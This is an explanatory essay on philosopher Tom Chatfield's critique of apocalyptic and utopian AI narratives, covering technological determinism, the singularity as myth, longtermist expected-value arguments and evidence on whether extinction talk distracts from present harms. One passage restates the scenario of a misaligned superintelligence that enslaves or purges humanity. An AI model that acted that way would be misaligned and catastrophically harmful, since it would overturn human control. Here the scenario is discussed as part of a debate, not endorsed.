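# Tom Chatfield's critique of apocalyptic and utopian stories about AI

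## Who Tom Chatfield is and how he thinks about technology

Tom Chatfield (born 1980) is a British writer and philosopher of technology. He argues that predictions of AI doom and predictions of AI salvation share a plot, in which machines determine the outcome and people can only wait. He took his doctorate at St John's College, Oxford, taught there, and has since written about a dozen books, including the textbooks *Critical Thinking* and *How to Think*, a study of video games (*Fun Inc*) and a thriller (*This Is Gomorrah*). His fullest account of technology is *Wise Animals*, which Pan Macmillan published in February 2024. He has consulted for Google and other companies, and he speaks widely on AI and ethics, including at the UK and European Parliaments, according to Profile Books' *Tom Chatfield*. In July 2023 he became chair of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), a non-profit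 that collects money due to writers for secondary uses of their work. ALCS (2023) credited him with leading the creation of its guiding principles on AI. His term ended in January 2025 (ALCS, 2025).

Chatfield objects to certain stories about AI, but he does not oppose the technology. He uses it for research and translation, and in an undated interview, Xpanding Horizons' *Tom Chatfield*, he describes piloting an AI tutor with the University of London that asks students questions instead of giving them answers. In Social Science Space's *Tom Chatfield on What Skills We Need in an AI Age* (2026), he says that despite the panic and hype, he feels hopeful about what AI will force educators to think through.

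In these stories, the singularity is a supposed point at which AI systems design ever better successors and change becomes too fast for humans to understand or control. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made "singularity" the usual name for the idea with a 1993 essay. (Chatfield, speaking off the cuff in one interview, credits the word to the novelist Robert Heinlein.) Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task, and extinction risk, in this debate, is the chance that advanced AI kills everyone. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. Many of its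 members hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists take even a small extinction risk very seriously because extinction would prevent everything that might have come after.

### People and their tools

Chatfield bases his objection to stories of AI doom and salvation on a general theory of technology, most of which concerns things much older than computers. In an extract from *Wise Animals* that the Idler magazine ran as *Book of the Week* (2024), he applies the word "technology" to all the "human-made artefacts that extend our grasp of the world", including clothes, clocks and cooking pots as well as phones.

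By that definition, technology is older than humanity. More than three million years ago, ancestors who did not yet belong to the genus *Homo* were sharpening stones, probably to butcher animals and break open bones. *Homo sapiens* appeared over 300,000 years ago, in a lineage that already made tools. Chatfield develops the example of fire in a podcast interview, The Examined Life's *What myths are we telling ourselves about technology?* Cooking drew more calories from food, artificial heat let bodies lose their hair and still stay warm, and fire helped people make glues for fixing stone heads to handles. Over many generations, the human body came to depend on things that humans had made. Scientific American's *Tools Are in Our Nature* reports that Timothy Taylor reached the same conclusion. He argues that tools stood in for big teeth and strong muscles, which freed energy for a brain that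 now makes up 2% of body mass and uses 20% of the body's energy. Chimpanzees dig with sticks but can manage without them, whereas early humans needed their tools to survive.

Many other animals use tools, and New Caledonian crows even have local styles of hook. Chatfield thinks people differ from them because they improve and combine their inventions, a process he calls "recursive iteration". His main example is the printing press. Johannes Gutenberg, working in Germany around 1450, combined wine presses, metal alloys, oil-based ink, the Roman alphabet and paper, a Chinese invention some 1,500 years old by then. Two centuries earlier, the Korean official Choe Yun-ui had adapted a method of minting coins to cast type in bronze. Chatfield adopts the economist W. Brian Arthur's idea that all new technologies recombine older ones, in a process that resembles biological evolution. He had made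 the same case earlier in a BBC essay, "Technology in Deep Time", which the Long Now Foundation summarises under the same title.

Chatfield concludes that there has never been a human nature without technology. So nobody can go back to one, and it makes little sense to picture people and machines as rival camps fighting over the future.

### Two delusions

In *Wise Animals*, Chatfield attacks several beliefs about technology that he calls delusions. Two of them are central to what he says about AI.

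The first is technological determinism, the belief that technology drives history along a fixed course that people cannot alter. He described it to Cal Flyn of the books site Five Books as the idea that "in the long run we are powerless". He objects that this is false and that it excuses everybody. If the course is fixed, no one could have done otherwise, so nobody is to blame, there is no reason to argue about what to build, and people should get out of the innovators' way.

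The other is the belief that technology is neutral, meaning that tools carry no values and only their use matters. This belief excuses a narrower group, the people who design, sell and maintain a product. If a harm lies wholly in how somebody used the product, these people have nothing to answer for, including whatever they failed to consider. In Flyn's *The best books on The Ethics of Technology*, Chatfield credits the historian Melvin Kranzberg with first saying, in the 1980s, that there are no neutral tools.

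Chatfield rejects both determinism, the belief that tools determine nearly everything, and the belief that tools are neutral and determine nothing. He therefore needs to explain how a tool can influence people without compelling them. He does so with the idea of an affordance, which is something a tool makes easy and so encourages its users to do.

Chatfield asks what a technology "wants", a device he borrows from the American writer Kevin Kelly. He is clear that this is a figure of speech. A car has no desires, but it makes some behaviour easy and some hard. It suits driving fast along tarmac and burning fuel, but not ambling across a field and looking around. It has to stand somewhere when nobody is driving it, so a city full of cars gives up a lot of land to parking. It favours large, central places to shop over small ones nearby, and it works best on roads it does not have to share. Over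 decades, the combined result is Los Angeles, a sprawling grid of highways and parking lots. He observes that the more desirable neighbourhoods are the ones where people can walk to the shops.

A resident who has known only Los Angeles may well conclude that every city has to be built around cars. But Los Angeles once had what Chatfield calls a wonderful transit system, which it lost to make way for them. He suggests first asking what people want from urban space, then considering what walking, bicycles, mopeds and trains make easy, as well as what cars do. He calls this an informed negotiation with our tools.

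Someone who believes technology is neutral could reply that a car may be good for driving, but the driver still chooses whether to drive. That is fair for a single journey. It is less convincing for a city where planners and manufacturers have already made driving the only sensible way to buy groceries. Chatfield's argument requires only that people do more of what is easy and that somebody decides what to make easy, not that cars hold opinions. This is hard to deny, and it is enough to show that designers share the responsibility.

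Los Angeles is a more awkward case for his attack on determinism, because it shows both that a different city was possible and how hard it is to get that city back once the highways are built. Chatfield admits a similar difficulty with email, his other worked example. Sending a message is free, even to two thousand people, so everybody fills everybody else's inbox. He says that seeing this doesn't let anyone escape it instantly. People can agree on rules about email or pick up the phone, but most of that takes the cooperation of others.

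### From determinism to doom and salvation

Chatfield links his thinking about technology to AI in the introduction to *Wise Animals*, part of which appeared online as *We need a conception of the human-made world that acknowledges its continuities*. He writes that the scale and momentum of modern technology make it easy to give in to the sense that our systems "will inexorably save or condemn us". He calls the determinism beneath this view "flawed at its foundations".

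Chatfield objects to the argument that technology advances under its own momentum until machines are more capable than people, after which the outcome depends on what the machines are like and people can only watch. An optimist and a pessimist can both accept this argument and disagree only about the ending. Chatfield therefore treats their views as one story. He expects hopeful evidence about AI to do nothing to correct it, because a person who moves from dread to delight still believes that nobody has a say. In the same passage, he objects to casting certain individuals and corporations as "avatars of destiny", since those who tell a story in which ordinary people have no influence tend to credit a few exceptional actors with it.

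The word "inexorably" limits who counts as a determinist in Chatfield's sense. It includes someone who says that AI will certainly destroy us, whatever anyone does, but not someone who says that AI may well destroy us unless companies and governments change course, since that person assumes they can. Chatfield's argument against determinism therefore applies only to the first view, and any objection he has to the second must rest on other grounds.

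### Does the history show that people can steer?

Three million years of toolmaking are strong evidence that technology is essential to human life, but much weaker evidence that people control where it goes. Early humans did not choose to have less hair or smaller teeth. Prospect's *Evolution* (2010) starts from the same chipped stones as Chatfield and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that "the technology evolved us". Even the friendly host of Xpanding Horizons opened by summarising *Wise Animals* as an argument that humans are not in the driver's seat, and Chatfield replied that his thesis was "kind of the opposite".

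The history of printing supports Chatfield's case a little more. Choe Yun-ui had metal type two centuries before Gutenberg, but his books did not circulate widely. Gutenberg had few letters to cast, a goldsmith's knowledge of alloys and a country full of wine presses. Such different results from similar inventions are evidence that technology does not follow a fixed course. But the future could be open without people being able to control it, as with the weather. Showing that people can choose among possible futures requires cases where they actually did.

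Chatfield offers two such cases in the Xpanding Horizons interview. Factories transformed the world, often brutally, and over the following decades societies responded with regulation, labour law, and wider access to schooling and the vote. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, which he attributes partly to a "delicate and imperfect" negotiation among governments and protesters. He concludes that human control over technology is real but "collective and belated", because people build first, then find out what they have built and correct it together.

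This is better evidence than the hand axes, but it has limits. The factory case shows people changing how they lived with industry, not deciding whether to have it, and Chatfield grants that industrial pollution is still a vast global problem. A determinist could accept that labour laws changed the factories and still say that somebody was going to build them. The nuclear case comes closer to a refusal, since governments have gone eight decades without using a weapon they had. But it is difficult to tell from a single run of history how much of that was restraint and how much was luck.

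Jon Turney raises the same problem in *Tom Chatfield*, his warm review of the book for The Arts Desk. He wanted to know how anyone is supposed to steer technology, and found "mindful delay, dissent, and disavowal" among the options but few pointers to putting them into practice. Almost the only example he could find was the Algorithmic Justice League, which grew out of a graduate student's discovery of racial bias in facial recognition systems. He also pointed out that most people have no access to a technology when it is new and easiest to change. Chatfield concedes part of this on The Examined Life, where he says that agency is "very unevenly distributed". He gave Flyn a somewhat fuller answer than Turney found in the book, suggesting rules that forbid developers to ignore the wider effects of what they make, and feedback that reports damage and injustice to people who can act on it. These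 are still closer to good principles than to a method. He also defended the Luddites, the machine-breaking English textile workers of the 1810s, drawing on Brian Merchant's account of them as a sophisticated labour movement.

Turney also noticed that Chatfield had written "we are embarked on an exponential path to something unprecedented", and asked whether the singularity might be coming after all. The charge of inconsistency is only partly fair, because a process can be fast without its outcome being fixed. But the speed does cause a problem for the theory. Societies took decades to bring factories under control, and could take that long because factories did their harm gradually and most people survived to object. Correcting a technology after the fact works only if there is time to do it and the first serious mistake leaves people able to respond. Both conditions held for cars and email.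 The people most worried about extinction risk doubt that they would hold for a superintelligence, and the history of fire or printing can't settle the question.

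## Why he calls the singularity a myth, and what he says about extinction

Chatfield makes his fullest case against the singularity in an interview that Kenneth Primrose, the host of *The Examined Life*, released on 2 July 2025, about sixteen months after *Wise Animals* came out. He makes the argument in pieces during the conversation, starting when Primrose mentions the English philosopher John Gray, who in Primrose's summary thinks the modern faith in progress resembles Christianity in what it promises. Chatfield agrees and applies the thought to AI. Put in order, his argument has four steps.

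1. People confuse progress with salvation. Progress, for Chatfield, is a limited achievement that somebody has to argue for, such as a plan to reduce the number of children who die of disease, with definite steps, a cost and a person prepared to defend it. Salvation ends all problems at once and for good.
2. The singularity is a story about salvation. Once it arrives, people no longer make their own history, and technology saves or damns everyone.
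3. Two kinds of superintelligence take the places of heaven and hell. An "aligned" one, whose goals fit human interests, looks after us. A misaligned one might regard humanity as an infection, and enslave or purge it. Believers want to know which of the two today's AI is leading to, a question Chatfield calls "profoundly theological".
4. A final judgment overrides ordinary ethics. If everything depends on how the story ends, the only test of what a person does now is whether it helps to bring about the right ending.

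Chatfield makes two slips, though neither affects his argument. He wrongly credits Heinlein with coining "singularity" in this sense. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had talked of an approaching singularity in human history. Chatfield also says that Gray writes about "process theologies", which he describes as a 19th-century American belief that humanity is building its salvation on earth. The term usually refers to a 20th-century school that grew out of A. N. Whitehead's philosophy. The belief Chatfield describes is closer to postmillennialism, whose followers, many of them American Protestants, expected a long age of Christian progress before Christ's return.

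As evidence for the first three steps, Chatfield notes that people say the algorithm has blessed or cursed them, and that they hope to upload their minds and live forever. He thinks they want technology to give them a sense of belonging to something larger than themselves, which it can't honestly do. A 2016 blog post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, titled *review of superintelligence*, had already described the singularity as "a new religion for the areligious".

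The fourth step matters most because it concerns the harm the story does, but it conflates two ideas. Chatfield's example is the Calvinists, Protestants who believe that God has already decided whom to save. He first says that people with such a belief can do anything they like on earth, then corrects himself and says that they judge their deeds only by how well these fit the final outcome. The first remark describes a fatalist, who thinks that nothing done now can change the ending, while the second describes a zealot, who thinks that anything done now might change it and that little else counts.

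Chatfield's objection to determinism already covers the fatalist. The zealot is a new target, and a more relevant one, since people who campaign against extinction risk clearly believe that campaigning can work. Such a person could decide that lying to the public or wrecking a rival's career was justified if it helped save the world. But high stakes lead to this conclusion only if one also believes that the best expected result justifies any means. Many people think a war is worth winning but that some ways of winning it are wrong. The Calvinists are also an awkward example, because the sociologist Max Weber argued that belief in predestination made them work and save with unusual discipline, as they looked for signs that God had chosen them.

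### A myth that might be true

Chatfield calls the singularity a myth because it gives form to an ancient fear that people are bringing about their own destruction. He doesn't mean that it is false, and says it "may have a lot of truth in it". Elsewhere in the same interview, he does use the word for a false belief, when he calls it a "foundational myth" that technology is an optional extra.

He had drawn this distinction before, in a BBC Future essay on technology and deep time that accepts much of the argument made by the singularity's supporters. New technologies combine old ones, so every addition multiplies the possibilities. Three components can be put together in six orders, four in 24, and ten in more than three and a half million. He also discusses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In a series that doubles, each new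 term is larger than all the earlier ones put together (8 is more than 1 + 2 + 4). Some thinkers have inferred that the next two years of computing will bring as much progress as all of history. This leads Chatfield to the singularity, which he calls "one of the defining myths of our digital age".

Chatfield asks whether any of it is likely but does not answer. He writes that taking the story literally is the least interesting thing we can do with it. He thinks it has force because human inventions already affect the planet far more than people can control, a mismatch he calls potentially tragic. People who work to prevent an AI catastrophe would say much the same.

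Chatfield thinks myths can be good guides. When Primrose asks for cautionary tales, he recommends several, including one about a deadly autonomous machine called Talos, a metal giant that the god Hephaestus made to guard Crete and that strides around the island destroying ships. He says the old myths warn about human weakness, about how easily power tempts us and our own creations seduce us. In the singularity story, as he tells it, the machines become the main characters and people disappear from the plot.

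### Whether likeness to religion counts against a forecast

A belief can resemble a religion and still be correct. Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, compares predictions about superintelligence to religion in more detail than Chatfield does. Thelot divides apocalyptic stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Predictions about superintelligence fit all six. From this likeness Thelot draws a conclusion that Chatfield avoids, that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

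The template fits too many stories, including warnings that could be true. Thelot's example of a rescue in a secular story is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids are real, and Chatfield's own BBC essay mentions the extinction in which the dinosaurs and three-quarters of the Earth's species disappeared. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for the planet, their announcement would have the prophecy, the threat and the hoped-for rescue. That would be a bad reason to ignore them, because only checking the orbit would show whether they were right.

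The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* applies the same standard to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence will kill us all. It says the only question that matters about such a claim is whether it is right.

The record of failed prophecies is better evidence than the resemblance. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, and The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. This record is a good reason to trust a forecaster's confidence less, but as The Guardian points out, a person can be a "serial doom-monger, and still be right". It is weak evidence about whether this particular danger is real, partly because no one would survive to record a correct prediction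 of human extinction.

The likeness to religion does weaken one kind of evidence for an AI apocalypse, which is how many people believe in it and how strongly they feel. If people tend to believe in end times whatever the facts are, their belief should persuade us of very little. The likeness doesn't make their arguments any better or worse.

Chatfield can accept all this. He objects to how people reason about the singularity, and says on The Examined Life that even if the heart of the story is true, the mythic lens is "precisely the wrong way to think about it". This position is consistent and doesn't require him to refute any forecast, but it also gives people who have estimated the risk of extinction no reason to lower their estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad offers one in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where he argues that the hypothesis depends on assumptions about growth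 that lack enough support. If he is right, the estimates should fall. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher whom Chatfield greatly admires, went further in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, an essay from before the era of chatbots, and called true AI "utterly implausible", a claim Chatfield has not made.

Chatfield criticizes the reasoning behind the forecast more than the forecast itself, so his criticism doesn't apply to people who take the forecast seriously and reason about it in an ordinary way. It applies very well to the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), treats an exponential trend in technology as proof that the singularity is inevitable and coming soon. It applies much less well to someone who thinks the danger is uncertain, proposes a safety test that companies must pass before they release a model, says what the test would cost and defends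 it in public. Chatfield wants people to work on reducing child deaths in the same way. Even the question he calls theological has a practical version, since engineers can check, though not perfectly, whether an existing AI system does what its designers intended.

### What he says about extinction

Chatfield has said little about extinction itself. He allows that the singularity story may contain a lot of truth, and he addresses the risk of extinction directly in the later of his two interviews, Xpanding Horizons' *Tom Chatfield*. There he says he is glad that some people worry about the existential risk of superintelligent AI, though he doesn't spend much time thinking about it himself. He believes too much attention to it can be dangerous because it obscures more urgent debates. He also says humanity arguably became capable of destroying itself in the 1940s, with the atomic bomb, and that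 it is "perhaps right" for people to become more nervous as their power grows.

So he neither predicts extinction nor rules it out, and he thinks somebody should be working on the risk. He has apparently never given a probability of extinction, a date for superintelligence or an opinion on whether companies should pause AI development. When Xpanding Horizons asked about regulation, he said he was no expert but liked the idea of "no go areas", such as total surveillance, profiling people by their genes, and careless experiments with viruses. None of these would limit how capable an AI system may become, so they don't show whether he would support or oppose a pause.

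Chatfield gives no numbers, which fits with other things he says. He told Xpanding Horizons that "to predict the future is to be wrong", and on The Examined Life he says he is very worried by people who are highly certain about volatile subjects. That is a fair complaint about anybody who is sure that AI will kill us, or sure that it won't. Someone who can't tell whether it will shouldn't treat the chance as zero.

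### The charge against effective altruists

Chatfield also criticizes effective altruists for overconfidence. (The automatic transcript of the interview reads "ethical altruists", evidently a mishearing.) He calls them well-meaning and brilliant, but says that many, though not all, wrongly assume that the best way to serve the very long term is to focus on it relentlessly. He thinks this commits them too heavily to certain priorities, and calls it "bad consequentialism".

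Chatfield seems more sympathetic to virtue ethics, which starts from good character, than to consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their results. The International Society for Science and Religion's profile, *Tom Chatfield*, says that *Wise Animals* presents virtue ethics as a model for developing and overseeing technology. In the interview, however, he argues on his opponents' consequentialist terms. If people who focus on the far future make it worse than people who attend to the present would, then longtermists should object to longtermism.

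He supports caring about future people. In the same interview, he praises Roman Krznaric's book *The Good Ancestor* and likes the idea that every planning meeting should include someone who speaks for those who will be alive in 2050 or 2060. With such a person in the room, he says, a library starts to look much better than a superstore. But this advocate considers a particular building and looks a few decades ahead, while longtermists may be thinking about millions of years.

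Bostrom gave a well-known example of their reasoning in a 2013 paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, there will be 10^16 (ten thousand trillion) future lives. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If an action reduces the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10^-8, its expected value is 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, so even this tiny reduction is worth a hundred million lives.

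Chatfield does no calculations in the interview, but his charge of overconfidence would apply here, because nobody can measure a change of 10^-8 in the chance that humanity survives, or even be sure of its direction. A campaign to slow down the most careful AI company, for example, might have a 60% chance of reducing the risk by Bostrom's tiny amount and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount, because less careful rivals take the lead. The expected gain would then drop from 100 million lives to 20 million. If the true probabilities were the other way round, the campaign would have an expected loss of 20 million lives, and the campaigners would probably never find out. A vaccination programme has a far smaller expected gain, but people can count the lives it saves and change the programme if it fails.

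That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on such tiny probabilities. A longtermist could reply that we should study which actions help rather than give up on the far future. They could also ask how Chatfield knows that attention to the present serves the long term better, since that is also a prediction about the distant future. He gives no evidence for it in the interview.

Concern about extinction can rest on the risk to people alive today. In March 2023, about a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Ian Leslie (2023) wrote in *A.I. risk for dummies* that many of them saw AI as a threat to people already alive. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 1%, the expected number of deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive now is 80 million, about as many as died in the Second World War. Many estimates are higher. Craig Oliver (2026), in *If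 AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, reports warnings of 10% and of up to one in four, which would mean 800 million and up to 2 billion expected deaths. These figures are judgments, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate.

The 80 million is the size of a whole danger, while Bostrom's 100 million is the value of reducing a danger by a minute amount. If only living people count, Bostrom's reduction of 10^-8 saves 80 lives, not 100 million, so his argument depends on lives in the far future. But if the risk is 1% and a policy could cut it to 0.9%, the policy would save 8 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today.

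Chatfield's criticism of long-term thinking applies to Bostrom's calculation but not to the one that counts only living people. He could still object that the 1% figure is overconfident, and the strength of the case depends heavily on that figure. If the risk were one in ten million, the expected number of deaths would be 800, and he could easily defend his preference for more urgent debates. But it is hard to see what would be more urgent than a 1% risk. To dismiss the case based on living people, he would have to argue either that the risk is far smaller than 1%, which is a forecast he has declined to make, or that nobody can do much to reduce it, which is close to the fatalism he attacks in *Wise Animals*.

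## What he thinks these stories hide, and whom they serve

Chatfield says that stories of doom and salvation draw believers' attention away from wrongs that are happening now, weaken their sense that they can act, and suit powerful companies. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and he has better evidence for some than for others.

### Hidden workers

On The Examined Life, Chatfield says that viewing the future through the singularity "effaces present complexities, wrongs, injustices, suffering". His best example of a hidden wrong, from earlier in the conversation, is the work of content moderators, who spend their days looking at disturbing material so that search engines and AI systems don't show it to everyone else. He says that if researchers tell these workers' stories, the moderators' conditions may eventually improve, and the rest of us will see that we are using "a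 material thing".

Chatfield blames the moderators' invisibility on the corporate habit of using abstract words like "cloud", which make a business that runs on labour and machinery sound weightless. He never says that talk of superintelligence hides the moderators. That is a natural inference, but he mentions them while discussing who has power over technology, well before the conversation turns to the singularity.

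### The sense that nobody can act

In the introduction to *Wise Animals*, Chatfield writes that many people believe their fate rests with a "technocratic elite", and that this belief leads them to give up collective responsibility. He reasons that if experts or machines will settle everything, there seems little point in taking part, but he doesn't give evidence about how people behave.

He is equally wary of stories in which technology companies have hijacked everyone's mind. On The Examined Life, he says that these supposedly perfect manipulators are bad at changing people's behavior over the long term, and that violence works much better. He points out that in Assad's Syria, the strength of your password mattered less than whether the secret police were threatening to kill your family. People have resisted even such threats, which he takes as a reason not to write off human freedom because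 of an algorithm.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer him some support. They report that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, while public concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. But they attribute the failure to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and the story's lack of connection to their own lives. Any of these could leave people unmoved by a warning without making them feel that action is useless.

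### Who gains

Chatfield makes his clearest statement about corporate interests in *How should we be talking about AI?* (2023), a published speech to an international congress of copyright organisations. He says technology companies present what is merely convenient for them as inevitable, and claim they can't do things that would only be inconvenient. For example, a company will say that AI is bound to be doing some job by next year, but that listing the system's training data is impossible. In his view, people who accept technological determinism let companies steer technology towards whatever suits their shareholders.

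*UK AI Regulation*, a position paper from ALCS, the authors' society Chatfield used to chair, attributes to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the statement that training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible. The paper uses the quotation for another purpose, but it is a good example here. Even if the statement is true, it shows only that companies need the material, not that they can't ask or pay for it.

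His other example is Palantir, an American data-analysis company named after the seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings*. On The Examined Life, he suggests that it suits the company to seem "kind of scary and magic" rather than like "a bunch of geeks doing regression analyses", a standard statistical technique. This is a guess about motive, which he introduces with "I think". The company could benefit because customers may pay more for a system that seems to see everything, and critics may decide that objecting is useless.

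Chatfield often says that companies gain from these stories. He also says that companies spread them for gain when he discusses "cloud" and, tentatively, Palantir. But he accepts the American technologist Jaron Lanier's point that much of the harm comes, without any malice, from systems optimised to hold people's attention. He doesn't accuse companies of promoting the fear of extinction to make money, though the science writer Philip Ball comes closer to doing so.

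His argument would not easily extend that far. A company gains if people believe its product is coming whatever they do. It may lose if they believe the product could kill them and governments can stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions whether talk of extinction caused the rush of investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract people from current harms.

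### "There's no such thing as ethical AI"

Chatfield had already connected superintelligence with corporate evasion in *There's no such thing as ethical AI*, an essay for the online magazine OneZero. He probably wrote it around 2020, since the undated copy on his website cites an article from September 2019 and what he calls a "2020 book".

He begins with the ethical codes in which Microsoft, IBM and DeepMind promise AI that is fair, safe, explainable and under human control. He welcomes these codes, but he worries about the belief that engineers can build the ethics in once everyone agrees on the principles. The 2019 article found that codes around the world were converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But it also found that people disagreed about what the principles meant, why they mattered and how to apply them. Chatfield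 thinks reasoning cannot resolve such disagreements. For example, a libertarian and a believer in a strong state will not agree on how much privacy to give up for security, so no engineer can program in the right answer.

He concludes that a code can only describe debates that people must have elsewhere. People who treat it as a solution are making a category error, he writes, or worse, committing "a culpable act of distraction and evasion". He translates the industry's "gig economy" as insecure temporary employment and its "human cloud" as cheap outsourced labour. He says we already know that the most powerful automated systems are for raising the value of companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook, or for strengthening states such as China. The important questions are therefore political, and they are for the people who own, regulate and live with these systems to answer.

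Chatfield calls superintelligence "perhaps the most telling myth of our time". He objects that it turns AI ethics into a struggle with existential threats and a project to hand society's biggest questions to superhuman machines, and presumably to the experts who look after them. He would rather people still be able to argue about what such systems are for, whom they serve and whether they need to exist at all.

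A recent dispute at Britain's Society of Authors fits his account of codes, because writing a charter did not settle what the members wanted. In October 2026 the society withdrew from its own Ethical AI Charter about a week after launching it, The Bookseller reported in *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash*.

The essay is less convincing about extinction. Moral disagreement makes it hard to decide how much privacy people should have, but libertarians and socialists both want to avoid extinction. Whether engineers can keep a very capable system under control is also partly a technical question, however the political arguments turn out. Chatfield is right that responsibility lies with people, but they may still need to know whether they can shut the system down.

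### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint about attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second read five about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ between groups.

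In the experiments, people rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. If Chatfield is right, people who had just read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the control group did.

Reading the extinction headlines mostly didn't lower people's ratings of present harms. In February, readers rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The one result in Chatfield's favour came in May, when readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Testing many hypotheses makes false positives more likely, and after the researchers corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). In the larger June experiment, the difference was 0.11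 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero. The extinction headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants still considered present harms more likely.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't stop people caring about bias or jobs. It is weaker evidence about attention, because participants could rate every danger highly, while politicians have limited time to divide among them. The study also tested the effect of only five headlines. Chatfield is worried about a way of seeing the future that people absorb over years of films and news, and the control group had presumably absorbed it too.

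*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from the safety side, says the experiments show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Emma Hoes's more careful wording fits the results better. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

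The experiments also can't show how lawmakers spend their time, where funders send their money or what editors print. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves these questions about institutions open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

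*Big bang, low bar* notes that extinction came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. This shows that the subject gained politicians' attention, but not that it drew their attention away from other subjects.

Experts, at least, have not all fixed on one danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Had they chosen at random, each risk would have been picked by about 12.5% of them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. But this survey, too, measures worry rather than money or time. A proper test would compare evidence such as parliamentary hearings, grants and front pages from before and after extinction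 became a mainstream topic.

### Progress that somebody has to defend

Chatfield's alternative begins by treating progress as a limited achievement, and his example is a plan to reduce child deaths from disease. He adds equal rights for all people and some dignity for animals on The Examined Life. These are large aims, and he doesn't say what they would cost, so he seems to use "limited" to mean that somebody states the aim and the reasons for it, and that other people can dispute both.

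In the 2023 speech, Chatfield used football to explain that the value often lies in the arguing. Even if a computer model could predict every Premier League result perfectly, declaring football "solved" and saying that the teams no longer needed to play would miss the reason people play and watch. Chatfield thinks that people make the same mistake about art, education, courts and democracy when they ask only whether AI can produce the same output, and he would rather ask what AI should do.

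People can then negotiate with what a tool encourages, as Chatfield suggests they do with cars and email. They can also use Krznaric's idea of bringing in an advocate for the people of 2050 or 2060. On The Examined Life, Chatfield imagines this advocate telling the developers of a building that they will get the fun and later generations will get an expensive, outdated shell. He does something similar when he visits technology companies. When people there tell him a product will make users richer or more productive, he asks what they want for their children.

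### A present choice: paying authors

The use of books to train AI tests this alternative in practice. Chatfield chaired ALCS when it surveyed writers in the summer of 2024, and he wrote a response for the resulting report, *A Brave New World?*. Of 13,574 respondents, 77% didn't know whether AI companies had trained models on their work, and 91% thought companies should ask permission. Among the 1,046 who believed their work had been used, only 7% said they or their publisher had agreed.

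Chatfield stressed that 81% would join a collective licensing scheme, which he took as a sign that writers were ready to engage with solutions. But that question was about a case where ALCS had secured compensation and individual deals weren't practical. He doesn't mention the more awkward response to a direct question about a licence to train AI, which 48% supported, 17% opposed and 35% were unsure about.

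ALCS's later work on licensing can't be credited to Chatfield, who was no longer its chair. In April 2025, ALCS and its counterpart for publishers agreed that the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) would develop a licence for AI companies, according to ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025). The licence is meant for authors and publishers who can't negotiate their own deals. CLA was aiming for the third quarter of 2025. The first stage opened in March 2026, when publishers were invited to opt in, and Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme* describes a planned online store where AI companies could obtain the texts.

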